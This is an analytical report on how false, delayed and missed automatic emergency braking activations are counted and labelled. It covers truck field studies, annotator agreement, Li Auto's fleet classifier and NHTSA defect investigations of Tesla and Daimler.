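Which company did better on braking depends on whether advisory activations count as false. Without them, Company A looks far better, with one false activation to Company B's eight. (The summary of this part of the report names Company A as the one with many false activations, but the report's figures show that it was Company B.) An advisory activation is one in which no avoiding action was required, so it is also false by the definition used here so far, which is braking when none was needed. With advisory activations included, 69% of Company A's braking was false, compared with 40% of Company B's.

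Both counts are valid. An engineer who wants to improve the radar needs the narrow count, because it includes only errors about what was on the road. But a driver whose truck brakes when he is about to overtake will not care that the radar correctly identified the vehicle ahead. Svenson, Grove and colleagues found in *Using Naturalistic Data to Evaluate Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems Performance* that 81% of the advisory braking events happened while the truck was approaching or passing the vehicle ahead. In the real conflicts, the other vehicle had usually done something such as brake or change lanes.

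The percentages also depend on a few people. One driver accounted for 64 of Company A's 234 braking events, and no other had more than nine. The reviewers used the video to rule out false activations for all 64, so he probably had so many because of how and where he drove. Company B's 27% is based on only 30 events, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 44%.

### From percentages to distances

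To estimate how often a driver should expect false braking, we have to divide the number of false activations by the amount of driving that produced them, rather than by the total number of activations. The study's headline total of over 3 million miles is misleading for this purpose because equipment problems kept some trucks from recording every type of activation. Svenson and colleagues report that Company A's braking events came from 38,605 hours of driving and Company B's from 11,758 hours.

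Company B's trucks therefore braked falsely about once in 1,470 hours, or once in 70,000 km at the study's average speed of roughly 48 km/h. Company A had one false activation in about 1.8 million km. That is a much better record, but with one event, the 95% upper bound is still about 2.6 per million km. A year and a half of data collection could not have established a rate below one per million km, even for Company A's system.

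The false braking was mostly brief. Company A's one case lasted 0.1 s, and the truck sped up slightly because the driver was pressing the accelerator. Company B's eight cases averaged 0.29 s, compared with 1.87 s in real conflicts. The eight false cases slowed the truck by an average of 4.6 km/h, although their average peak deceleration was only 0.15 g. Braking at 0.15 g for 0.29 s slows a truck by only about 1.5 km/h, so one or two of the eight were probably much longer and harder than average. The driver was also braking in four of the nine false cases.

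The stationary-object alerts were nearly all false. Overpasses, overhead signs and guardrails on bends set them off. These alerts only made a noise, but they show why a maker of radar-only systems might design them not to brake for stationary objects.

The study could not measure how often automatic braking failed to activate when it was needed, because the reviewers looked only at moments when a system had activated. It also could not show how many crashes the braking prevented. In 97% of the real conflicts with automatic braking, the driver was looking at the road ahead, and many drivers had already started to brake. Some of these activations would also count as unnecessary under the strictest of the three definitions.

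### Lane warnings and the driver's intentions

Half of the trucks had lane departure warning. The warning sounded when the truck appeared to touch a lane marking, unless the turn signal was on. Most warnings followed an intentional lane change without a signal. Very few were false by the reviewers' definition, and those came from causes such as reflective tar, snow and old markings.

The share of unnecessary warnings again depends on which departures are counted as needing one. If only accidental departures do, about two thirds of Company B's warnings and over three quarters of Company A's were unnecessary. Grove and colleagues see some value in these warnings because a safety manager can use them to find out who isn't signalling. This benefits the company, but drivers probably don't appreciate it.

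To tell an intentional lane departure from an accidental one, a reviewer has to infer the driver's intent from a video of the driver's face. This is easy when the driver looks away from the road while the truck drifts over the line, but harder when the driver looks straight ahead and cuts a corner. The reviewers also had no side view of the truck, so they couldn't judge precisely whether a wheel had reached the marking.

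A smaller percentage of Company B's warnings were false, but a driver would get a false warning about every 5 hours from its system, compared with about every 20 hours from Company A's. This is because Company B's system gave 14.5 warnings an hour and Company A's gave 2.4. The researchers could not explain the difference in hourly rates. They had usable lane data from only 19 drivers of Company A's system, and routes, traffic and weather may have contributed.

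Drivers could press a button to turn the lane departure warning off for 15 minutes, which was intended for roads where the camera had trouble reading the markings. Most rarely used it, but 13% pressed it more than twice an hour. Svenson and colleagues watched the videos and found that some of these drivers kept the system off by pressing the button again whenever it changed colour. Others turned the warning off while a second driver slept in the cab, because the warning imitates a rumble strip and is loud enough to wake people.

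### The newer truck study

NHTSA commissioned a follow-up study from Virginia Tech almost immediately. The project started in November 2016 and was to examine the newest systems in 150 trucks (NHTSA, 2017). According to the agency's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the study was needed because nobody knew whether products with several sensors and better radar software had reduced false and nuisance alerts. Some of the new systems could also brake fully for stationary objects and pedestrians. The pandemic and equipment shortages delayed data collection until August 2021.

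Svenson (2025), in *NHTSA Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Research*, lists 117 trucks, 150 drivers, 1.89 million miles and about 277,000 activations. The study's first stated aim is to assess whether the activations were valid, but NHTSA doesn't appear to have published any results on this, ten years after the project began.

The new results will have the same limit as the old ones. The distance is almost exactly 3 million km, which would be just enough to show a rate below one false braking per million km if there were only one system and it never braked falsely. But there are two systems, so if the distance is split in proportion to their recorded hours, even no false braking would give upper bounds of about 1.6 and 2.6 per million km.

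### Three engineers and 204 braking events

Figures like these also depend on who reviews the events. Betschinske and Peters tested this by showing the same events to three people with a background in automotive engineering. They compared the answers with each other and with an automatic rule.

The simplified AEB would have braked 358 times in open-loop replay of the drone recordings. In 108 of these cases, the car or the other road user left the drone's view before the predicted collision, so nobody could see how the situation ended. Another 46 had possible errors in the data or in the annotators' notes. Excluding both groups left 204 cases.

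The annotators watched each event from above, as moving outlines, for at least five seconds from the moment of activation. They could watch more of the recording and look at graphs of speed and other data. They answered these questions on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement:

1. As the driver, would you wish for an intervention?
2. Is the situation critical?
3. Would there have been a collision if nobody had braked?
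4. Would you label this a correct activation?
5. Do you agree with the rule's classification?

The first three match the three meanings of "needed". The fifth came last because the annotators saw the rule's answer only after committing to their answers on the other four.

### Comparing the prediction with what followed

The rule is meant to answer the third question by calculation. The AEB braked because it predicted a collision, so the rule checks whether that collision would have happened if nobody had braked. The recording often can't show this directly, because the driver did brake. The researchers therefore construct a hypothetical car that follows the real car's path but keeps the acceleration the real car had at the moment of the prediction, as if the driver had noticed nothing. The other road user moves exactly as in the recording.

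For example, a car is travelling at a steady 36 km/h (10 m/s) when a cyclist crosses 15 m ahead. In the recording, the driver brakes and stops in time. The hypothetical car doesn't brake and reaches the cyclist's line after 1.5 s. If the cyclist was still in the way at that moment, the outlines of the car and cyclist touch and the activation counts as correct. If the cyclist had cleared the car's path after 1.2 s, the activation counts as false, even if the situation looked frightening.

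The rule has a second condition. With *D*ₕ as the smallest distance between the outlines for the hypothetical car and *D*ᵣ as the smallest distance in the actual recording, an activation is correct only if:

*D*ₕ = 0 and *D*ᵣ > 0

If the outlines touch in the recording itself, either there was a real crash or the positions are wrong. Unless a crash was documented, the rule treats the positions as wrong and classifies the activation as false. Betschinske and Peters wanted any mistakes to be of this kind, because calling a good activation false is safer than overlooking a bad one.

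They also had to assume that the other road user would have behaved the same way whatever the car did. They argue that this is reasonable over a few seconds, but it's least convincing where people give way to each other. For example, a pedestrian may step off the kerb because the driver is visibly slowing down. The hypothetical car doesn't slow down, so it hits her, and the rule classifies the braking as correct even though she would have waited for a car that kept going. The researchers wanted to avoid errors in that direction.

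By this rule, 36 of the 204 activations were correct and 168 were false. A manufacturer could not sell a system with that record, but the researchers built this one to be simple and to generate events.

### How far the annotators agreed

All three annotators gave the same answer to the fourth question, the overall label, for 73% of events. The researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance as Cohen's kappa does, but works for any number of annotators and for answers that have an order:

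α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the disagreement observed between annotators, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same answers were assigned at random. On an ordered scale, "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree" count as a smaller disagreement than "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree". Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Alpha was 0.697 for the overall label. Betschinske and Peters treat 0.67 to 0.80 as acceptable and higher values as strong, so this is near the bottom of the acceptable range. The three questions about the driver's wishes, danger and collision scored between 0.642 and 0.711. The paper's results table lists these questions in a different order from its questionnaire, so it isn't certain which one the annotators found hardest.

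The fifth question had the highest full agreement of any question, at 76%, but an alpha of only 0.12. Alpha was low because the answers were so one-sided. The paper's percentages imply that all three annotators strongly agreed with the rule on 155 of the 204 events, which accounts for the whole 76%. When nearly every answer is "strongly agree", three people choosing answers at random in the same proportions would also agree most of the time.

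In a simplified example, three annotators judge 100 events, with only two possible answers for each. All three agree on 76 events, and one person differs from the other two on the remaining 24.

| | Nearly all answers are "agree" | Answers are evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| Events with full agreement | 76 | 76 |
| Share of "disagree" answers | 8% | 50% |
| Observed disagreement between pairs, *D*ₒ | 0.16 | 0.16 |
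| Disagreement expected by chance, *D*ₑ | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Alpha | −0.08 | 0.68 |

The annotators accepted the rule in nearly all cases. Alpha was only 0.12 because when one of them objected, the others usually didn't, so their answers are little help in finding the events that the rule got wrong.

### Where people and the rule parted

At least one annotator was neutral or disagreed in 21 of the 36 activations that the rule classified as correct, but in fewer than one in ten of the 168 that it classified as false.

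In 18 of the 21 cases, the car was still accelerating or only just starting to brake. The hypothetical car keeps accelerating and hits something, but the real driver could have avoided the collision by reducing acceleration by much less than 1 m/s². An annotator would understandably hesitate to say that this driver needed emergency braking. In the other three, the hypothetical car would have reached the other road user more than a second later than the AEB had predicted. Betschinske and Peters suggest adding a measure of how hard the driver would have had to brake, which seems right, although someone would have to choose the threshold.

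The objections to classifying activations as false all concerned close passes, often of a pedestrian or cyclist. The rule requires contact, but some annotators evidently thought a very small gap was reason enough to brake, and so applied the second definition of "needed" instead of the third.

Betschinske and Peters also report that the annotators agreed with the rule more than with each other. On the five-point scale, two annotators' overall labels differed by 0.40 points on average, while an annotator's label differed from the rule's by 0.31. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because most events were easy and the rule always gives an extreme answer. The annotator who most often chose a middle answer differed from the rule by 0.51.

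After the annotators saw the rule's classification, the average difference fell to 0.24. They may have noticed something they had missed, or they may have deferred to the computer. The size of the fall is hard to interpret, also because the questions weren't identical.

### The overlap that nobody saw

In 38 events, the outlines of two road users overlapped in the recording. Real vehicles can't overlap without crashing, so these were errors in the data. The researchers had told the three annotators to look for such overlaps. Each annotator flagged between 50% and 97% of them, and all three missed one of the events. In three other events, at least one annotator mistook a close pass for an overlap.

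Reviewers who watch the same small rectangles on the same kind of display tend to have trouble with the same events. If three reviewers each missed one overlap in ten independently, all three would miss the same one only once in a thousand, but shared difficulties probably make this more frequent. A program can compare the coordinates and find every overlap, so there's no good reason to give this job to people.

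### Using the rule beside human reviewers

Betschinske and Peters advise against replacing human labelling with their rule for now. They propose using it to suggest labels in advance, to provide an extra measurement, or to check consistency. The consistency check is the best supported of these uses. In their study, annotators answered before seeing the rule's result, which kept their opinions independent and showed where they differed from the rule. A team could do the same and send only the disagreements to a senior reviewer.

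Suggesting labels in advance would save more time, but reviewers' judgments would no longer be independent. Earlier experiments on suggested labels gave mixed results, and nobody has measured how often a reviewer would accept a wrong suggestion about braking. A team that wants to save the time could withhold the suggestion for a random tenth of events and check whether the verdicts on those events differ from the rest.

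The rule also takes almost no effort to run, so a team could apply it to the collision predictions that never led to braking, which would be far too numerous for people to watch.

These findings rest on only three annotators and one simplified AEB, and the view from above limits them further. The replays didn't show brake lights, turn signals or faces. Annotators couldn't tell whether a pedestrian had seen the car or whether the driver was paying attention, so their answers about the driver's wishes were partly guesswork. The researchers think, plausibly, that video from the driver's position would improve agreement, but they didn't test it. Gaps are also harder to judge from behind a windscreen than from above, and the truck reviewers couldn't place the wheels precisely even with forward video.

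The larger gap for camera-based systems is that the simplified AEB had no camera, so none of its false activations came from a neural detector reporting an object that wasn't there. In a real test car, the rule would have to use the positions reported by the car's own perception system. Suppose the detector mistakes a shadow for a stationary vehicle and keeps reporting it until the car brakes to a stop just before the shadow. The hypothetical car would have hit the reported vehicle and the real car didn't, so both conditions hold and the rule classifies the braking as correct. Betschinske and Peters recognize that their method needs extra checks for perception errors. The simplest check is to have a person look at the camera image with the detector's box drawn on it. In this example, the person would see that the road is empty.

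## Sorting activations from customers' cars

Together, customers' cars accumulate distance much faster than test cars. Li Auto had delivered more than 1.5 million vehicles by December 2025, according to Pandaily's *Li Auto Surpasses 1.5 Million Cumulative Deliveries*. If each covers 15,000 km a year, together they drive 3 million km in a little over an hour. The 20 test cars in the earlier example would need more than a year to drive that far.

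ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, requires carmakers to keep monitoring a system after release and to check whether the estimate of remaining risk made at release was accurate (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). But customers' cars produce too many activations for people to review. Li Auto's cars record thousands of AEB activations a day, and Hao and colleagues report that less than 5% of them are false or delayed. The company therefore trained a neural network to sort the activations so its analysts can concentrate on suspected failures.

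### From upload to retraining

At dawn, a scheduled program collects the latest AEB events. Software extracts the movements of the car and nearby objects for the classifier, and stores details such as the time, weather and braking distance in a database. The classifier labels each event "true" (Li Auto's term for a correct activation), "false" or "delayed". This takes less than an hour, so the results are ready when the analysts start work.

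Analysts use a web page to filter the events by predicted label, weather, speed, type of object and other details. Each event links to its full sensor data. Analysts correct any labels they disagree with and try to work out why the car braked late or for no reason.

Li Auto retrains the classifier every quarter, with the corrected events added to the training data. Without retraining, the classifier's performance fell by 1.5% in three to four months because updates to the cars' perception software changed the data it received. Retraining recovered the loss and typically improved performance by 2–3%.

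### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives measurements rather than images, with 20 sets per second from before and after the activation. For each of up to 32 tracked objects, these include the position relative to the car, size, heading, speed, acceleration and rate of turn. The classifier also receives similar data for the car itself, along with the accelerator position, brake pressure, steering angle and a signal that marks when AEB started and stopped braking.

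The network is a transformer, a design that learns which parts of its input to combine. It first summarizes each object's movement from that object's measurements over time. It then relates the summaries to each other and to the car's own movement, and calculates a score for each of the three labels.

The classifier has an easier task than the AEB had because its data continue after the activation. It can use the outcome, such as the car stopping 30 cm from a bicycle.

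People labelled the roughly 100,000 events in the training and test data. About 96,000 were true activations, about 1,900 were false and about 1,900 were delayed. A classifier that labelled every event "true" would be right 96% of the time but would miss every false or delayed activation.

### Synthetic failures

To give the network more failures to learn from, Hao and colleagues make synthetic ones, mostly by altering true activations. To simulate a delayed activation, the software moves the object closer. If the car stopped 4 m short, the software subtracts between 2 and 6 m from the distance to the object, so the car stops less than 2 m away or hits it. To simulate a false activation, the software shifts the object sideways by the width of a vehicle or deletes the object's data.

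The software also copies the movements of the car and the object from real failures into other scenes, and removes some of the other road users from real failures to vary the background. It rejects any altered scene in which the object overlaps another one, but it doesn't check whether people would really behave as the scene shows. For example, a driver who was about to stop 4 m closer to a cyclist would probably have braked harder. The team uses one synthetic failure for each real one, because precision fell slightly with two.

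None of these alterations reproduces the delays described earlier, which occur when the tracker gives an object a new identity. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examines a similar problem in simulated motorway driving. The vehicle ahead disappeared from the perception data for more than 0.4 s, and the controller treated it as new when it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 s late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The researchers caused these gaps deliberately, so the results don't show how often such gaps happen on real roads.

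### Filtering suspected label errors

Hao and colleagues estimate that about 1% of the events labelled "true" are really false or delayed. They consider the other labels almost perfect, because experts analyse suspected failures carefully. The team tries to remove the mislabelled events, because training on them makes the classifier less likely to recognize similar failures.

The filter relies on the fact that a network has trouble learning a label that contradicts the rest of its training data. A first model goes through all the training events 32 times. After each round, the software calculates the "hardness" of every event labelled "true", which is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's confidence in that label. It then updates a running average:

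*H*(new) = 0.95 × *H*(old) + 0.05 × (1 − *p*)

The average retains information from the early rounds, before the model has begun to memorize wrong labels.

To find out how hard mislabelled events are to learn, the team labels some known failures "true" and measures their hardness. It then discards events above a cut-off, which the published formula sets at the average hardness of these planted errors plus one standard deviation. A filter with that cut-off would always keep at least half of the planted errors, so the plus sign may be a misprint for a minus.

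The filter helps, however, as the next table shows. It discards about 0.75% of the events labelled "true", or nearly 600 events in the training set, without anyone looking at them. That seems a waste, since these events are the most likely to be hidden failures. At 100 a day, analysts could check them in about a week.

### What the classifier achieved

The researchers set the classifier to find 90% of each kind of failure, then measured its precision. The last column of the table shows how many events analysts would have to check to find 90 out of 100 delayed activations.

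| Version | Precision, delayed | Precision, false | Events to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 44.2% | 45.7% | 204 |
| Three models combined | 49.8% | 48.6% | 181 |
| With synthetic failures | 56.5% | 55.3% | 159 |
| With the label filter as well | 60.1% | 59.7% | 150 |

Each improvement reduces the analysts' work, but two out of five flagged events are still false alarms according to the labels. The test set contains only about 190 failures of each kind, so a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

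### How a 1% label error hides one failure in five

A 1% error rate among events labelled "true" can mean that people miss a large share of the failures. At the test set's ratio, people labelled 50 of every 52 events "true", one "false" and one "delayed". If 1% of the "true" labels are wrong, those 50 events include half a failure on average. That makes 2.5 real failures per 52 events, one in five of which is labelled "true".

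This makes the classifier's real recall uncertain. At 90% recall, it finds 1.8 of the two labelled failures. If it finds none of the 0.5 hidden failures, its real recall is 1.8 out of 2.5, or 72%. If it finds hidden failures as often as labelled ones, its real recall is 90%. The true figure is probably in between, because events that people mislabelled may also be hard for a network trained on their labels.

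The same errors can make precision look worse than it is. A test set of 10,000 events would have about 385 labelled failures and 96 hidden ones. With 90% recall and 60% precision on the labelled failures, the classifier would flag 577 events, and 231 of them would count as false alarms. But if it also found 90% of the hidden failures, 87 of those false alarms would be real failures, and its true precision would be 75%.

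Randomly checking events that the classifier labels "true" would show which case is closer to reality. Suppose the cars record 3,000 events a day and analysts check 30 of those labeled "true" each day. After a month, they should have found about five failures if the real recall is 90%, or about 13 if it is 72%. They would need to review more carefully than the original annotators did to avoid overlooking the same failures.

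Hao and colleagues don't describe a check like this. Their analysts search mainly for events that the classifier has labelled "false" or "delayed". If the classifier labels a failure "true", the mislabelled event can enter the next training set unless the filter removes it.

### Checking the workload figures

According to Hao and colleagues, the system processes thousands of events a day, and fewer than 100 of them need human review. They call this a 95% automation rate.

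At the test set's ratio, we would expect about 115 failures among 3,000 events a day. With 90% recall and 60% precision, the classifier would find about 104 of them and flag about 173 events in total, well over 100.

There are several possible explanations. If 100 events are 5% of the total, Li Auto records only about 2,000 events a day, and the same calculation gives 115 flagged events, which is much closer to 100. Failures may also have become rarer than they were in the test set. The company may also use a stricter threshold in production or have analysts check only some of the flagged events, and either practice would mean that people catch fewer failures than the 90% recall suggests. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

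After several months, the company reported finding 80% more delayed and false activations with 50% less manual work. If both figures cover the same period, each hour of work yields 3.6 times as many failures as before. But the paper gives no counts, and a growing fleet would produce more failures even if the classifier were no better than the old method. If the 80% is instead an increase in the share of failures found, the old method found at most 56% of them.

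It is also unclear why automating 95% of the reviews saved only half the work. Perhaps people had never reviewed every event, or the remaining cases take the longest.

### When the object list is wrong

Like the Darmstadt rule, the classifier relies on the perception system's object data, so it can repeat that system's errors. For example, *Dual-AEB* (2024) describes how a conventional AEB can mistake an advertisement on a bus for a pedestrian and brake. The object data would then contain a pedestrian close to the car, and the classifier might well label the braking "true". The false pedestrian's movement might reveal the mistake, since it would exactly match the bus's. A stationary false object, such as the shadow in the earlier example, would be harder to spot.

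For one kind of synthetic failure, the software imitates braking for a nonexistent object by deleting the object's data. This doesn't represent phantom braking well, because a real car brakes for a phantom when its data shows an object that isn't there. Synthetic failures copied from real ones are more realistic because they include errors such as dust that the perception system reported as an obstacle.

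An analyst who opens the sensor data can see that there is only an advertisement, but she is unlikely to open it if the classifier has labelled the event "true". A second program that doesn't use the object data could help choose which events she reviews. *VLM-AutoDrive* (2026) adapts models that process images and text to sort dashcam clips into normal driving, near-collisions and collisions. If such a model labels a clip "normal" although the car braked hard, an analyst should look at it. These models need special training for the task, partly because the critical moment often lasts only 5 to 15 frames.

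Another option is to compare two sensors. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a test vehicle with one perception model that uses camera images and another that uses lidar, which measures distances with a laser. In one test, the models gave different results for a poster, which the lidar model left unlabelled. The system records such scenes so that engineers can use them for retraining. This method can't find errors that both models make.

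### Looking for braking that never happened

None of these methods finds missed activations if the car uploads data only when AEB brakes. Carmakers need other signs that something went wrong.

The driver's reaction can help sort activations. Volkswagen Group's *Learning from data* explains that an upload can be triggered by AEB braking, full braking by the driver or a sudden evasive manoeuvre. The car sends camera images, the detected objects, its speed and its steering angle, so an engineer can see whether the detector missed someone. The Europe-wide rollout was due to begin with Volkswagen-brand cars in January 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Learning from Data* (2026). Drivers must consent and can withdraw at any time, so the data may not represent all drivers.

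As with replayed drives, an engineer still has to estimate whether AEB would have been needed if the driver hadn't reacted. Simulation may help. Volvo Cars' *We're using AI and virtual worlds* describes turning records of emergency braking, sharp steering and driver intervention into realistic 3D scenes. Engineers can add or remove road users and change how they behave to produce thousands of variations of one incident. But uploads triggered by the driver's reaction will miss cases where a driver passes close to a cyclist without noticing.

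Crashes are a clearer sign. Tesla counts major and minor collisions in a US fleet of more than three million cars, and Li Auto combines owners' reports with data from impact sensors in the car body. Wang and colleagues report that cars with Li Auto's learned AEB travelled 35% further per accident than cars with only the rule-based system, or had 26% fewer accidents per kilometre.

This is encouraging but not strong evidence that the new AEB misses less. The paper doesn't report the number of accidents or whether the two groups had similar drivers and roads. The count may also include accidents that AEB can't prevent, such as being hit from behind. To find missed activations, someone has to review each crash and decide whether AEB should have braked.

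### Running new software silently

Carmakers can also run new software in customers' cars without letting it control the car. Tesla calls this "shadow mode". In a letter to California's vehicle authority, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, the company says it can compare new features with its existing system and with what drivers do.

Li Auto ran its learned AEB silently for the first 10 million km. People reviewed every time it would have braked, and a team of AEB specialists independently checked the results. Wang and colleagues report more than 100 correct activations for every false one. Silent activations are easier to judge than real ones because the new software doesn't affect what happens next, although the driver or the existing AEB may.

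Like the percentages in the truck study, this ratio doesn't show how often a driver would experience false braking. With 1,000 correct activations and 9 false ones, the rate would be about one false activation per million km, but 10,000 correct and 90 false over the same distance would give the same ratio with ten times as much false braking. The reviewers also had no separate category for delayed activations, so they may have counted some late braking as correct.

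Silent running can reveal missed activations when the new software and the existing AEB disagree. If only the new software would have braked, a reviewer can check whether the existing AEB missed a danger. The new software may have missed one if only the existing AEB braked. But if both use the same object data and a pedestrian isn't in it, neither will react to her.

The perception software also needs silent testing, and *Verification and validation* describes a trial with a lane-marking detector. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) suggests adding a program that is trained only on normal driving and flags anything unusual. Such a program might catch a miss even if nobody braked, but many unusual scenes are harmless, so people would have more false alarms to review.

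The remaining option is for people to review random samples of driving in which the system did nothing. *TriDrive* (2026), a study of driver monitoring, did this to look for missed warnings. It estimated that 191 of the moments it sampled per hour of manual driving warranted a warning but had none, with a wide interval of 0 to 518. One dangerous situation can cover many consecutive moments, so the study cautions against reading this as 191 missed warnings an hour.

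Random sampling is even less practical for AEB, because missed activations are probably much rarer. If AEB misses one necessary activation per million km and the average speed is 50 km/h, it misses one every 20,000 hours of driving. A reviewer who watched 1,600 hours of video a year would expect to see one about every 12 years.

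## Braking without cause: what defect investigations found

A carmaker can search its own logs for unwanted braking, but a safety regulator usually has to start from what drivers report. In the United States, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation reads owners' complaints and decides which point to a possible safety defect. The cases in this section cover more than two million vehicles and involve owners' reports of braking for no visible reason. The published files describe in some detail what drivers experienced but rarely explain what went wrong in the software.

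### From a complaint to a recall

The office receives more than 6,000 complaints a month, according to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). Staff assigned to a manufacturer read the complaints about its vehicles every day. They also receive the reports manufacturers must file on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and repair instructions for dealers.

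NHTSA has no set number of complaints that triggers an investigation, according to *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*. Investigators rank each suspected defect on a grid by severity and frequency. Severity depends on how serious the injuries could be and whether the driver would notice the problem in time. On the general version of the grid, a defect that gives no warning and could kill someone reaches top priority at the second of five frequency levels. A defect that causes only minor injuries, such as soft-tissue damage, never reaches top priority, however common it is. How unwanted braking ranks therefore depends heavily on whether investigators judge its severity by the whiplash that drivers have reported or by the worse crash that could happen.

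If the office's director considers the evidence strong enough, the office opens a preliminary evaluation and sends the maker a list of questions. NHTSA (2022) enclosed 758 owners' reports with its letter to Tesla. The 14-page letter asked for all consumer and field reports about false braking, and reports of crashes, injuries, deaths and damage claims, according to FOX 5 NY's *More than 750 complaints that Teslas brake for no reason* (2022). Collision Repair Mag's *Pump the Brakes* adds that Tesla faced penalties of up to $24,423 a day if it didn't answer promptly and fully.

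If the answers don't settle the matter, the office opens an engineering analysis. Investigators can then inspect and test vehicles, survey owners and ask other manufacturers for comparable data. Either stage can end in closure or a recall. By law, a safety defect is one that creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash. A manufacturer must report a defect within five working days of when it knew or should have known about it. Manufacturers usually start a recall before NHTSA makes a formal finding, but the agency can order one if they refuse.

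NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation aims to finish a preliminary evaluation in 120 days and an engineering analysis in a year. In *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), the Transportation Department's inspector general found that 26 of the 27 investigations it checked from 2018 and 2019 had missed their targets. The preliminary evaluations had been open for 617 days on average. The auditors also checked the public files of 13 investigations, and more than half lacked at least one required document.

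The auditors also recommended a consistent procedure for negotiating with manufacturers about how to resolve a possible defect. NHTSA disagreed but promised to record the outcomes. These negotiations settle many cases without a formal investigation.

### What a complaint count can show

Investigators can learn from a complaint about the road, the weather, the speed and what the driver saw. If hundreds of people who don't know each other describe the same thing, the problem is probably real, and the details their complaints share can help engineers decide where to look.

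However, the number of complaints is a poor measure of how often cars brake falsely. Nobody knows what share of drivers complain, and that share rises when the problem is in the news. A car that brakes falsely once a year could draw as many complaints as one that does so once a month, if owners of the second have learned to put up with it.

Drivers' accounts aren't perfectly reliable either. Drivers may have overlooked a real hazard, or they may disagree with the system about how close is too close. To distinguish these cases from braking for a phantom object, investigators need the car's log and images, which a written complaint doesn't contain.

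### Tesla: slowing down on sunny highways

NHTSA opened its best-known case on braking without cause in February 2022. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) cites 354 complaints about Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y from model years 2021 and 2022, and estimates that 416,000 cars were affected. By the time the agency closed the case on 29 June 2026, that number had grown to 695,000. The preliminary evaluation had lasted 1,594 days, about 13 times the target.

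The investigation concerned cars slowing down under Tesla's cruise control or its more advanced driver assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. In *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), NHTSA calls this "separate and distinct" from AEB. The reported braking happened only when the driver had switched on one of these systems, whereas AEB monitors the road whether or not they are on, and gives audible and visual warnings when it brakes. The complaints therefore can't be used to estimate how often Tesla's AEB brakes falsely, even if both functions rely on the same cameras.

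Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. These figures correspond to decelerations between 1.5 and 8.9 m/s², from moderate braking to nearly the hardest a car can manage on a dry road. Many said the braking happened on fast roads in sunshine, with shadows on the surface. Most drivers pressed the accelerator to override it.

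NHTSA identified no collisions, and a simple calculation shows why that is plausible. If the driver behind brakes the same way but 1.5 s later, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. For a loss of 20 mph, that is 8.9 m/s × 1.5 s, or about 13 m. A car following two seconds behind at 110 km/h has a gap of about 61 m and would not hit the Tesla, but a car following 10 m behind would.

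The agency doesn't name a cause. It found that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with" the company's move in mid-2021 from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone. This fits the reports about shadows, since a shadow returns no radar echo and radar data could have helped rule out an obstacle falsely detected by the camera. But Tesla changed its software at the same time, and the agency published no comparison of cars with and without radar, so the timing is little more than a reason to suspect the move to cameras alone.

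The complaint numbers are also hard to interpret. NHTSA reports 1,182 complaints of its own and 25,731 from Tesla, for a total of 25,900 after removing duplicates. The same table lists 3,547 unique vehicle numbers, but it is unclear which reports this count covers. If it covers every report, each of those cars had about seven reports on average. About 0.5% of cars would then be affected, rather than the 3.7% obtained by counting each report as a separate car.

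NHTSA reported 354 complaints in its opening document but 314 for the same date in its closing document. Investigators may have removed duplicates or unrelated complaints, but neither document explains the difference.

Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the unexpected braking, but complaints to NHTSA had more than doubled by early May. The agency notes that complaints tended to rise with publicity, and some were probably about braking before the updates. In July 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for newer data in *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024). The agency counted only 45 incidents reported in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

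The updates probably helped, because fading publicity alone can't easily explain a fall this large. Some owners may also have sold their cars, stopped using cruise control or given up complaining. A count of braking events per kilometre before and after the updates would have shown whether they did help. Tesla may well have given NHTSA such data, but the closing document contains none.

NHTSA closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". The closing document states that closure is not a finding that the cars had no defect, and the agency can take further action if new evidence appears.

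### Daimler: the same trucks with different braking systems

The largest open case about heavy vehicles covers an estimated 250,000 Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. In these trucks, AEB does cause the braking. NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in May 2023 and upgraded it in October 2025 (NHTSA, *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*, 2025).

The agency reviewed reports about 347 trucks. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. The document doesn't describe the fatal crash or establish that false braking caused it. Its table lists one fatal incident but zero fatalities, and gives the number of reports Daimler received as 345, while the text gives 315.

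Daimler told the agency that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by 5 mph. By the calculation used for Tesla, a driver following 1.5 s behind would then lose only 3.4 m of the gap. If the truck braked from 90 km/h to a stop, the same driver would lose about 37 m, so a few long activations could account for most of the danger. The braking time and speed loss for each event would be more informative than an average.

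About 7% of the Daimler reports involved a crash, compared with none in the Tesla case. The share of all false activations in these trucks that lead to crashes could be lower, because professional drivers may not bother to report a brief tug on the brakes, whereas a haulage company has to deal with a crash.

The trucks had either one of three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system or Wabco's OnGuard. NHTSA found similar failure rates for the three Detroit Assurance versions and a significantly lower rate of claims for OnGuard on trucks of the same models and years. Because the trucks were otherwise alike, the difference is unlikely to come from their brakes or the kind of vehicle. This suggests a cause in the systems themselves, perhaps a design choice that Daimler kept across versions.

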